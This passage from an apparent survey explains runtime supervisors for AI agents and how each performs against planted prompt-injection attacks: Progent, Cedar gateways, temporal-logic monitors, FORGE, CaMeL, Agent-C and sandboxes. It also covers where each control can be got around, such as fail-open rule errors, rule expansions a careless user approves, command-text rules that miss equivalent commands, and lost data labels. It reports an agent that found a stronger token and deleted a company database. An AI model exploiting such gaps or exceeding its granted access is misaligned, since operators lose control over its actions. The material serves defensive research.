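In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the supervisor blocks any tool call that no rule allows, which is the opposite of AgentSpec's default. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on their arguments. Its conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, or match text against a pattern. If one rule allows a call and another forbids it, the supervisor blocks it.

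Without a record of approvals, the closest version of the office agent's payment rule is an amount limit and a list of payees. In simplified Progent notation, it might be:

```
allow send_money(payee, amount)
when payee in ["Marlow Catering", "Hill Florists"] and amount <= 500
```

This rule allows some harmful payments. Suppose the agent pays Marlow's invoice for 480, then finds a reminder that Marlow sent before the money arrived, and pays 480 again. The second call is identical to the first, so a rule that checks each call separately can't block it without also blocking the first.

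The rule also blocks some legitimate payments. If extra guests raise the final bill to 620 and the user approves it, the supervisor still blocks the payment because it is over 500. Raising the limit to 700 would allow this payment, but it would also allow larger mistakes. The two-state automaton handles both cases correctly because it checks for an unused approval.

When Progent blocks a call, it can end the run, ask the user, or send the agent a message explaining the refusal. It sends a message by default, so the agent can try something else.

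### Rules that change during a task

No fixed limit suits every task, so Progent has a language model write rules for each task. When the user asks the agent to deal with the caterer's invoice, the first rules might allow only reading the inbox. After the agent reads the invoice, the rule-writing model might propose allowing a payment of exactly 480 to Marlow. But the invoice came from outside, so a forged one could lead to a similar proposal.

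Progent therefore compares the proposed rules, P′, with the current rules, P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent adopts the new rules automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent checks rule updates with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver looks for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones blocked. If it finds one, the update is an expansion and needs approval. This method depends on Progent's limited rule language and would not work in general for AgentSpec, whose conditions can be any Python function.

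The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow without approval. This protects the user only as well as the broadest approved rules do. Suppose the user has allowed emails to anyone, and a planted message causes the rule-writing model to restrict the recipient to an attacker's address. The new rules allow less than the old ones, so Progent adopts them without asking for approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the related concern that hostile text in tool results could lead to an update that relaxes the rules. The solver catches such an update, but a careless user may still approve it.

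### How many attacks Progent stopped

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. In its attacks, someone plants instructions in data that the agent will read, such as an email. The agent used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence, 2.5% with only the initial rules, and 1.0% when the rules could change during the task. On ASB, a similar benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

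These tests automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee did not affect the results. The low rates depended on the rule-writing model, which must have rarely proposed the permissions that the attackers needed.

When a person reviewed the initial rules and the expansions, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would never allow unrestricted payments or add a malicious address to the list of recipients. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have few updates to check.

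Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of tools the task needed. Rules that people wrote with more knowledge of the tools stopped all of these attacks.

Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. Progent is not designed to stop these, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel and the attacker's hotel is a valid choice.

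### What Microsoft and Amazon ship

In June 2026, Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification, software that companies can attach to agents built with different tools. The harness sends the software a snapshot of the agent's situation at up to eight points, including before and after each model call and tool call, and the software applies the company's rules each time. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, it can return "allow", "warn", "deny", "escalate" (ask for approval) or "transform" (replace the content with a changed version, such as one with private details removed).

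AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, made its own system generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's calls to its tools and checks each one against rules written in Cedar, a language AWS developed for specifying who may do what. As in Progent, the gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it.

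| | Microsoft's Agent Control Specification | AWS's Cedar rules |
|---|---|---|
| When the check runs | At up to eight points in the agent's loop | When a tool call passes through the gateway |
| What a rule can see | Whatever the harness puts in the snapshot, which can include earlier calls | The caller's identity, the arguments of this call and the current time |
| If the check fails | The software returns "deny" | The gateway denies every call if it cannot run the check, but skips a single rule that causes an error |

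Microsoft's software keeps no memory, so its rules cannot take an earlier call into account if the harness leaves it out of the snapshot. It also does not block calls itself, so a call goes ahead if the harness ignores a "deny". AWS's gateway does block calls, but only those that pass through it, so it does not cover a shell on the agent's own machine.

AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* warns that a gateway set up without permission to evaluate the rules denies every tool call, including those the rules permit. This is inconvenient but safe. A single rule that causes an error can be more dangerous because, according to Cedar's documentation, Cedar ignores that rule and decides using the others.

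Suppose one rule permits refunds and another forbids refunds above 500. If the second rule causes an error, the first still applies and a refund of 5,000 can go through. If the limit is a condition of the permitting rule, an error leaves no rule that permits the refund, so the gateway blocks it. AWS prevents many such errors by checking rules against the tools' definitions in advance, but it still seems wise to put limits in the permitting rule.

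Cedar has no loops or memory, so software can translate its rules into logic and search them for mistakes. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that can never permit anything because it applies only to customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum". The same analysis can show whether a revised set of rules allows more than the old one. AWS also has a language for rules about earlier calls, but InfoQ (2026) reports that this analysis does not work on those rules.

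The analysis cannot detect whether a rule matches what its author meant. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement is for refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule tests whether the amount is below 500. The rule contains no contradiction, but it would block a legitimate refund of exactly $500.

Trying a rule on real work is one way to find such mistakes. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to have the gateway evaluate a new rule without enforcing it, and count the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed. Someone still has to judge which of those requests were legitimate. A count of zero can also be misleading, because a missing permission can make this mode fail without a clear error message.

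### Tools with fewer choices

Rules about single calls work best when a tool has a few arguments with definite types, such as a number or an item from a short list. *Schema constraints* describes how AWS's system gives each argument a type based on the tool's description. An upper limit on a whole number covers every value the agent could enter. The body of an email also has a type, "string", but that type indicates almost nothing about the email's effect. A rule meant to block a promise can search the text for particular words, but the agent could make the same promise in many other words.

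Even for simple tools, rules need to check the arguments. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that chooses which tools a task needs but ignores their arguments. That defence stopped fewer attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work, because it had to allow or remove each tool entirely.

AgentSpec's results also fit this pattern. The robot had separate actions such as picking, pouring and turning things on, so a rule about pouring only had to check what the robot was pouring onto. The code agent acted through a single tool that ran Python, so its rules had to detect dangerous code in the text of a program. The tests differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

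If a tool is hard to write rules for, its designers can change the tool. An example rule from AWS forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order. The customer's membership level comes from a login token that the language model cannot alter, but the model fills in the order date itself, so an agent that is mistaken or under an attacker's influence could get a refund for an old order by entering a recent date. The designers could change the tool to accept only an order number and look up the date in the shop's records. The tool would then have to apply the 90-day limit itself, because a Cedar rule can check the arguments of the call but not what the tool looks up.

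For the office agent, designers could replace send_money(payee, amount) with pay_invoice(invoice_id). The new tool would take the payee and amount from invoices the user has approved, and reject any invoice it had already paid. The second payment of 480 would be impossible, and the approved bill of 620 would go through. If the agent has no other way to pay and there are twelve open invoices, it can make at most twelve payments, whatever text it writes. Ammann's traffic-light kernel likewise had no operation that could turn a green light straight to red.

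Designers can also remove tools that a task does not need. AWS's gateway leaves a tool out of the list it gives the agent if the rules would always deny calls to it. This may save the agent some useless attempts, but the gateway still has to check every call, since the agent might learn the tool's name elsewhere.

Narrower tools also rule out some legitimate work. For example, pay_invoice cannot pay a deposit before the caterer has issued an invoice. AWS notes that replacing an agent with a completely fixed workflow defeats the purpose of using a language model. It also warns that checks are hard to audit when scattered across many tools. A sensible compromise might be to have tools look up facts such as dates and account numbers, and to keep the limits a company wants to review in a central set of rules.

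Narrow tools can still be dangerous together. Suppose the office agent also has a tool that changes a supplier's bank details. It could enter a fraudster's account number and then pay a genuine, approved invoice. Rules about single calls might permit both steps, because each is normal office work.

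## What do rules about an agent's history and the origin of its data add?

Suppose the office agent calls read_inbox, get_transactions and send_money on both Monday and Tuesday morning. On Monday, the inbox contains the caterer's invoice, the account history shows earlier payments to the caterer, and the agent pays the account number in that history. On Tuesday, a stranger emails asking the agent to pay a difference owed from March. The account history is the same, but the agent pays an account number that appears only in the email.

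*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs like these from a banking test. A rule about the last call can check only the payee and the amount. Someone could write a list of payees beforehand, as in Progent, but would have to update it for every new supplier. A rule about the agent's history can use the bank's records instead.

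### The payment rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, so a rule can refer to earlier steps in a trace. In this notation, the office agent's payment rule is

□ ∀p ∀a: send_money(p, a) → ◆ approve(p, a)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every step of the trace |
| ∀p ∀a | For every payee p and every amount a |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
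| ◆ | At this step or some earlier one |
| ¬ | Not |
| ● | At the previous step |
| S | Since |

In words, whenever the agent pays an amount to a payee, the user must already have approved that amount for that payee. Unlike the two-state automaton, this formula lets one approval cover repeated payments. A longer formula uses up the approval:

□ ∀p ∀a: send_money(p, a) → ●(¬send_money(p, a) S approve(p, a))

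This version requires that, up to the previous step, the agent has not made the same payment since the user approved it.

The rule that separates Monday from Tuesday concerns the payee's origin:

□ ∀p ∀a: send_money(p, a) → ◆ known_payee(p)

The supervisor records known_payee(p) when account number p appears as a sender or recipient in the account history. The caterer's number qualifies on Monday, but the stranger's never does. This rule can't replace the approval rule, because it would let the agent pay a known supplier any amount.

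Kekatos and colleagues use a version of temporal logic that can also set time limits. For example, ◆[0, 24 h] consent means someone consented within the last 24 hours. Under that condition, a supervisor would allow an agent to export data 12 hours after consent but not 48 hours after.

All these formulas look only backwards. They are safety properties, and a supervisor with the right records can evaluate them before the call runs.

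### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested such rules only on runs that other researchers had recorded. They converted each run into a list of events and gave it to MonPoly, an existing program that checks a log against a temporal formula and reports every violation.

The runs came from three collections. AgentDojo provided 6,680 runs with an attack and 123 ordinary ones, all by GPT-4o. STAC contains 483 attacks that build up to a harmful action through a series of harmless-looking calls. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents at work, each labeled safe or unsafe.

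The initial set had five generic rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a setting or operating a device.

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | No harmless runs to test |
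| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

The AgentDojo figures come from replaying runs of a 2024 model, so they describe how the rules perform, not how current models behave. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, early enough for a live supervisor to intervene. But a replay cannot show whether the agent would have tried something else once blocked.

A supervisor that interrupted 29.3% of ordinary runs would be disruptive, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the generic rules only for choosing which runs a person should review. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 19 of 24 ordinary runs, because moving money is a normal part of banking. On R-Judge, the rules were only slightly more likely to flag an unsafe record than a safe one. Most of the harm there comes from the meaning of the agent's words,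 such as bad advice, which the pattern of calls doesn't reveal.

The AgentDojo result also provides little evidence about temporal logic, because the recorded runs contain no approvals. The condition "◆ approve" is therefore never true, so each rule flags every action of a given type, which a list of keywords would have done equally well.

MonPoly seems to have worked correctly, since two other monitors, one with a mathematical proof of its algorithm, flagged the same number of STAC attacks, 347. The mistakes came from how Kekatos and colleagues labelled the tools. They sorted tools into types by looking for words in their names, and one of the words that marked an approval was "ack", short for "acknowledge". It also matched invite_user_to_slack, so inviting someone to the messaging service Slack counted as an approval and silenced later warnings. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection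 from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### What the payee's origin adds

The rule about known payees depends on history, and it was more precise than the generic rule about moving money when Kekatos and colleagues compared the two in the banking runs. They ran the same comparison on office tasks, with a rule that flags an email only if the recipient never appeared in a directory field, such as a meeting's participant list.

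| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: any message or shared file without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule nearly halved the false alarms in banking but lost about one in nine detections. The banking comparison includes only 25 ordinary runs, so the drop from 44.0% to 24.0% means 6 false alarms instead of 11. The size of the drop is much less certain than its direction. Across 700 ordinary banking runs from all the models in AgentDojo's records, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not have added any, because it flags only some of the transfers that the generic rule flags.

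A false block rate of 24% is still high. Some false blocks are unavoidable because a first payment to an honest new supplier is indistinguishable under this rule from a payment to a fraudster. An approval for that specific payee would distinguish the two, but the recorded runs contain no such approvals.

### Missing approvals and a twelve-field record

Kekatos and colleagues looked for approvals in user messages as well as in tool names. Every AgentDojo run has only one user message, which sets the task at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve a proposal from the agent. In STAC, users write more than once, but only 3 of the 483 attacks contain an approval before the harmful step.

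They then examined τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks whose instructions require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. The customer writes about seven messages per run, and 52.5% of the 1,980 runs contain an explicit approval before the change. Approvals are therefore easy enough to find when the agent's workflow includes them. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a rule would catch.

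The three attack collections record the order of the calls but not when they happened, so Kekatos and colleagues could not test time limits on real runs. They used logs they wrote themselves instead, and MonPoly gave the right answers. This shows that the language can express time limits, but not how useful those limits would be.

They propose that future tests record twelve fields for each event. For a payment to the caterer, the record might look like this:

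| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 5 December, 10:42 |
| actor | The office agent |
| tool | send_money |
| action | Payment |
| object | Invoice 118 |
| recipient | The caterer's account number |
| source | The result of get_transactions |
| approval_id | The user's approval of 480 for this account |
| session_id | This morning's session |
| state_before | Balance of 2,000 |
| state_after | Balance of 1,520 |
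| trust_domain | The bank's records |

Existing collections record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and recipient. They lack timestamps, approval and session numbers, the states before and after the call, and the trust domain. The harness could fill in these fields with little overhead while the agent works, though state_after is available only after the call, so it can only help with later decisions. The approval field will stay empty if the agent never stops to ask for approval.

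The source and trust_domain fields matter because text from outsiders can corrupt a provenance record. In the case Kekatos and colleagues tested, however, tying each value to a lookup the agent had actually made fixed the problem.

### FORGE follows influence through a run

The payee rule traces one value, but a rule against leaks has to cover everything that may have influenced a message. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a supervisor that records a run as a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a point, with arrows to the later points it may have influenced.

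Its rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. A slightly simplified rule against leaks is:

```
Tainted(x) :- FromOutside(x)
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y)
Deny(x) :- ExternalEmail(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x)
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it came from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted event. Because the second line refers to itself, taint spreads along any number of arrows. HasSecret spreads from confidential files in the same way. FORGE blocks any email to an outsider that is both tainted and secret.

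This is less strict than Schneider's ban on sending anything after reading a file, because an agent that has read only confidential files can still write to outsiders. But FORGE can't observe which parts of its input a language model used, so it treats everything the model writes as depending on every message the model was given. If the office agent opens a customer's file and then reads the caterer's email, the rule blocks any reply to the caterer, even one unrelated to the customer. Recording dependencies that don't exist causes false blocks like this one, but missing a real dependency could let a leak through.

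Palumbo and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo. The agent, again GPT-4o, also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence added to the reminder | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model picks the tools the task needs | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, refusing important actions after untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |
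| FORGE, checking each action and its arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The rules in the third row block consequential calls once the agent's context contains untrusted text. An office agent has to read its mail, so under these rules it could do little afterwards. The rules in the last row instead check whether the user asked for an action's effect and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. They stopped almost as many attacks and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks.

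Even so, the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did with only the reminder. Choosing tools in advance is much simpler and stopped most of the attacks with half that loss in completed tasks. Stopping the remaining attacks is probably worth the extra false blocks if one could cause a wrong transfer, but probably not if the worst it could do is misplace a calendar entry.

FORGE did better on customer service, where the rules came from written company policies. With three models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. When FORGE blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent can correct itself. The gain was concentrated in the airline tasks where FORGE had blocked a call, and the success rate on those tasks rose by 31.1 percentage points. Checking a call typically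 took less than a millisecond.

The graph can also cover several agents. In a system that investigates the side effects of drugs, agents needed a supervisor's approval before they read drug labels from a US government database. Without FORGE, they made 40 unapproved reads in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. The blocked agents requested approval and tried again, which raised the average time per trial from 59 to 67 seconds.

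FORGE's guarantee depends on an accurate graph and on complete mediation, which a program could defeat by opening its own network connection. In the AgentDojo tests, FORGE did not check the agent's final written answer, and a few attacks succeeded through that answer.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, avoids the coarse tracking by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails and other untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

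For the caterer's invoice, the plan might be:

```
mail    = read_inbox()
invoice = extract(mail, "the caterer's invoice")
send_money(invoice.payee, invoice.amount)
```

The planning model never reads the mail, so a hostile email can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change the payee that the second model extracts. The interpreter therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value that the program computes from others inherits their labels. Before each call, a rule checks the labels on the arguments.

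Because the interpreter tracks each value separately, it can distinguish cases that FORGE's rule against leaks treats alike. A reply that the plan builds only from the caterer's email does not inherit the labels of a customer's file, even if the agent opened that file just before.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks and completes a comparable number of tasks. A test by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that CaMeL reduces task completion more than this. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacks. They did not run the same model without CaMeL, so the model itself may have caused some of the failures. In 22 tasks, the plan ran but did not do what the user wanted. A stronger planning model would probably do better on these.

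CaMeL and the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built also each wrongly blocked 17 of the 97 tasks, including 6 of the 16 in banking. One of their example rules shows why banking is difficult. It forbids a payment if either the payee or the amount came from an untrusted source. An amount in an emailed invoice is untrusted, so the rule blocks legitimate invoice payments as well as fraudulent ones unless the user supplies the amount.

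The fixed plan also limits the agent. Outside text can influence which branch of the program runs, but only among branches the planning model wrote beforehand. If the caterer emails that the invoice is wrong and a new one will follow, the agent can't adapt unless the plan already has a branch for that case.

CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to a group of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) studies systems where one agent gives tasks to others. If an agent copies text from a database into its instructions to a second agent, the text loses its label and the second agent treats it as part of a trusted request, even though both agents follow CaMeL's rules correctly. The paper's fix is to send trusted instructions and untrusted data separately. This gap rarely mattered in the paper's tests, where attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2%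 when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the fix. The fix reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

### Checking a plan for what must happen later

CaMeL's own rules examine one call at a time and have no direct way to state what must happen before or afterwards. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeLoT, adds rules about order and checks them before the plan starts. It translates the plan into a small state machine and gives it to a model checker, like those that engineers use for interlockings. One rule for an agent that handles security alerts is:

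AG(create_ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

AG again means "in every reachable state", AF means "eventually, on every path", and ∨ means "or". Every ticket the agent creates must eventually be resolved or reach a more senior team.

This is a liveness property, which no supervisor can enforce by blocking actions one at a time. CaMeLoT can check it because it has the complete plan and can reject one with a path that leaves a ticket open. It then sends that path to the planning model and requests a better plan. The agent may still leave the ticket open if a tool fails or CaMeL blocks a call partway through the plan.

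Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for this agent and one unsafe plan to break each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the plan that broke the rule about a value's origin. The researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows what the extension can do but doesn't measure how often agents write such plans. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, which makes it reject some safe plans.

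### Enforcing order one call at a time

Most agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so they have no complete plan to check. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which is built for such agents. One of its rules for an online shop lets the agent open an order only if it has already looked up the customer's identity and the result matches the order's owner.

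While the language model is generating its output, Agent-C checks each proposed call as soon as it is complete. It adds the call to the trace and uses an SMT solver to determine whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. For models available only through a company's servers, Agent-C has to resend the whole request, which costs more because it uses more text.

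Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench. These are the results for ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025:

| Supervisor | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard, a second language model that judges each call | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

The 100% result confirms that the software enforces its rules, as its design guarantees, but not that the rules match the shop's policy. For example, the policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The formula Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, so something else has to check who owns the card.

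The last column is more informative. With Agent-C, the agent completed more than twice as many tasks within the rules as it did alone. Part of the gain comes from runs that would otherwise have broken a rule. The comparison with AgentSpec is less clear, because a programmer could also write a check of the agent's history into an AgentSpec condition by hand. The result depends partly on how well Kamath and colleagues translated the policy. On airline tasks with the same model, the agent completed slightly more tasks with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

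Stronger models gained less from Agent-C. On ordinary retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93.0% of runs without Agent-C, which raised its completed tasks from 76.5% to 80.5%. But when the customer was trying to make the agent break a rule, the same model followed the rules in only 23.5% of runs without Agent-C. Agent-C's main drawback is that tasks take longer. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a supervisor.

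### When blocking makes an agent less compliant

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal logic both to block calls and to score finished runs. Its rules can require, for example, that the agent cite something after every search. Before each call, AgentLTL checks whether the call would definitely break a rule. It can't tell this in advance for rules about what must eventually happen, so it checks those at the end of the run.

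Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial procedures with up to 50 calls. A run's score was the weighted share of its rules that the agent followed. In one setting, when a call broke a rule, AgentLTL blocked it and gave a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. This raised the average score for five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered it for the other two, which had already done well.

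In a stricter setting, AgentLTL ended the run after the agent broke the same rule three times. This setting had the lowest published scores of the three for three models, including one that fell from 0.83 to 0.72. An agent stopped early can't complete the steps that the remaining rules require. Outside a test, it could also leave a transaction half finished.

The tools in these tests only did arithmetic, so the effects may be larger or smaller in real work. Producing the rules also takes work. Elkoussy and Perez generated theirs automatically from correct runs, and an office would first have to produce such runs for each of its procedures.

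AgentLTL can also apply a rule about origin to the agent's final answer. In a separate test, agents answered questions about where functions are located in public software projects. The rule required every file name and identifier in an answer to have appeared in a tool result. Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers met the rule, probably because it drew on training data about the projects. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to rely only on what they had retrieved, more answers met the rule. For the two larger models, most of the additional answers that met it were refusals, which pass because they contain no names to check.

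## What can be constrained when the agent writes and runs its own programs?

Rules about an agent's history rely on named events such as send_money and approve. But when the office agent calls run_shell, the harness records the same event whether the program lists files, emails a customer or wipes the disk. A supervisor can try to work out a command's effect from its text before it runs, or it can limit what the program can do while it runs.

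### Rules on the text of a command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies permission rules to the text of shell commands. For example, a user can allow every command that begins with "git log" and deny every command that begins with "git push". The software around the model enforces these rules and splits chained commands to check each part. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule denying a program covers only the form in which Claude usually runs it, and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

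Such rules are weak because there are unlimited ways to write a command with the same effect. If the agent runs a script, the command may show only the script's name. The supervisor could read the script too, but no checker can decide in general what a program will do, so a longer list of patterns will still miss some cases. The agent can also get past a rule without trying to. If the user asks it to free disk space, it might run a cleanup tool that deletes the backup folder, although the command never mentions backups.

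Lists of allowed commands have the same weakness if they include an interpreter, such as Python, which runs any program the agent gives it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 43% of active command-line users had a rule allowing an interpreter in June 2026, and another 5% allowed every shell command. Users write these rules to avoid constant requests for approval, and probably few mean to allow everything.

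### Limiting effects where they occur

Any program the agent writes can change a file or open a network connection only through a fairly small set of system calls, and the operating system can check each one. This gives the supervisor a fixed set of operations to constrain, much like those in a railway interlocking, but acting on files and network addresses instead of points and signals.

Some effects occur on other people's computers, so the check has to be there too.

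| Effect | What can check it | Example of a rule for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a file | The operating system | Write only in the folder for this task |
| Contacting another computer | The operating system, or a relay that all traffic passes through | Connect only to the mail server and the bank |
| Using an online service | The service, which checks the agent's access token | Add backups, but do not delete them |
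| Spending money | The bank or card company | Refuse payments beyond the 1,000 on a prepaid card |
| Making other system calls | The operating system | Do not interfere with programs the agent did not start |

The spending rule holds even if the agent writes its own program to contact the bank, as long as the prepaid card is the only means of payment the program can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise notes that code written by agents can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment offers. Removing something from the environment is therefore often easier than writing a rule about how the agent may use it.

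### Three ways to protect a backup

Suppose the user tells the office agent never to erase the backup of the accounts. One copy is in a folder on the user's computer, and another is with an online storage provider.

A rule on command text might block any command that contains both a deletion and the name of the backup folder. This stops the most obvious mistake but not the cleanup tool. It also blocks a harmless command that deletes an unrelated file and then lists the backup folder.

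A file permission can let the agent's programs read the backup folder but not change it. The cleanup tool then fails when it reaches that folder, and so does any other program the agent starts under the same limits. The permission has to cover the folder as well as the files in it, because many operating systems treat deleting a file as a change to its folder. It also has to prevent overwriting, since that destroys a backup too. But the agent then cannot remove old backups when the disk is full, even if the user asks it to. The permission also doesn't protect the online copy.

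For that copy, the provider can issue a token that lets the agent read backups and add new ones but not delete any. The provider checks every request on its own servers, so this limit holds even if the agent gets around the restrictions on the user's computer. Adding a backup must not replace an older one with the same name, and the token must not let the agent shorten how long the provider keeps backups.

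The agent also must not be able to find a more powerful token. The PocketOS agent found one, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent's deletion of the company's database caused a 30-hour outage. Blocking the token from deleting backups would not have helped PocketOS if the token could still delete the storage volume that held them.

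### Weld and Etzioni's list of things to protect

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, considered a similar case long before language models. A user asks a "softbot", or software robot, to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable files without copying them to tape. Weld and Etzioni proposed giving agents constraints on effects, such as

dont-disturb(written_to_tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

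This means that every file f must either be on tape or still exist. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the variables,

W₀ ⊨ Cθ ⇒ Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

W₀ describes the world at the start, Wⱼ describes it after step j, and ⊨ means that the statement follows from the description. Anything that satisfied the condition at the start must keep satisfying it, but the agent does not have to repair violations that were already there.

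Their agent was a planner, a program that builds a plan from actions with known effects. Before adding an action, it compares each effect with each constraint. If it finds a conflict, it has four possible responses:

- Disavow the conflict, if the effect was already true at the start.
- Confront it, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that condition is false when the action runs.
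- Evade it, by adding steps that keep the constraint true anyway.
- Refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

If the softbot considers deleting paper.tex, which is not on tape, it cannot disavow the conflict because the file exists at the start. It cannot confront the conflict either, because the deletion is unconditional. It must copy the file to tape first or leave it alone. If no safe plan exists, the softbot refuses the user's request, because dont-disturb constraints take priority over orders.

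A weaker constraint, restore(C), lets the agent violate C during the plan as long as C holds again at the end, and an order can override this constraint. For example, the agent may decompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards.

This planner gives a much stronger guarantee than a prompt does, because it never produces a plan that is harmful according to its own model. That guarantee is only useful if the model is right. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete information, that nothing else changes the world, and that each action's description lists all its effects. A program that an agent has just written has no such list of effects.

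Someone also has to list everything worth protecting, and even the tape constraint leaves things out. It lets the softbot erase the tape as long as the original files still exist, so it does not mean "never erase the backup". The softbot can also edit a file and then delete it, losing the changes, if the description of the edit fails to mark the tape copy as out of date. More constraints could fix these gaps, but a real computer also holds settings, calendars and passwords, and users may disagree about which changes are harmful. Useful work has to change or use up something, so Weld and Etzioni ask how much harm to allow rather than trying to rule out all of it.

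### What current sandboxes enforce

A sandbox avoids much of this listing because it allows changes in only a few specified places and protects the rest by default. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, have sandboxes that the operating system enforces on shell commands and any programs those commands start. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

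| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | The workspace, which includes temporary folders |
| Network access | Normally none until the user or a reviewing model approves a destination | Off unless the user turns it on or approves a command that needs it |
| Credentials | Commands can read them unless the user lists them as protected | The cloud version removes configured secrets before the agent starts |

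Both products also stop sandboxed commands from changing certain settings files inside the writable folders. Otherwise an agent could give itself more permissions, which would violate the requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor.

Claude Code can also hide a credential from the programs that use it. The program receives a placeholder, and a relay outside the sandbox substitutes the real value when the program contacts an approved service. The program therefore can't copy the credential, but it can still do anything the credential allows at that service. If the PocketOS token had been hidden and Railway had been an approved service, the agent could still have deleted the volume.

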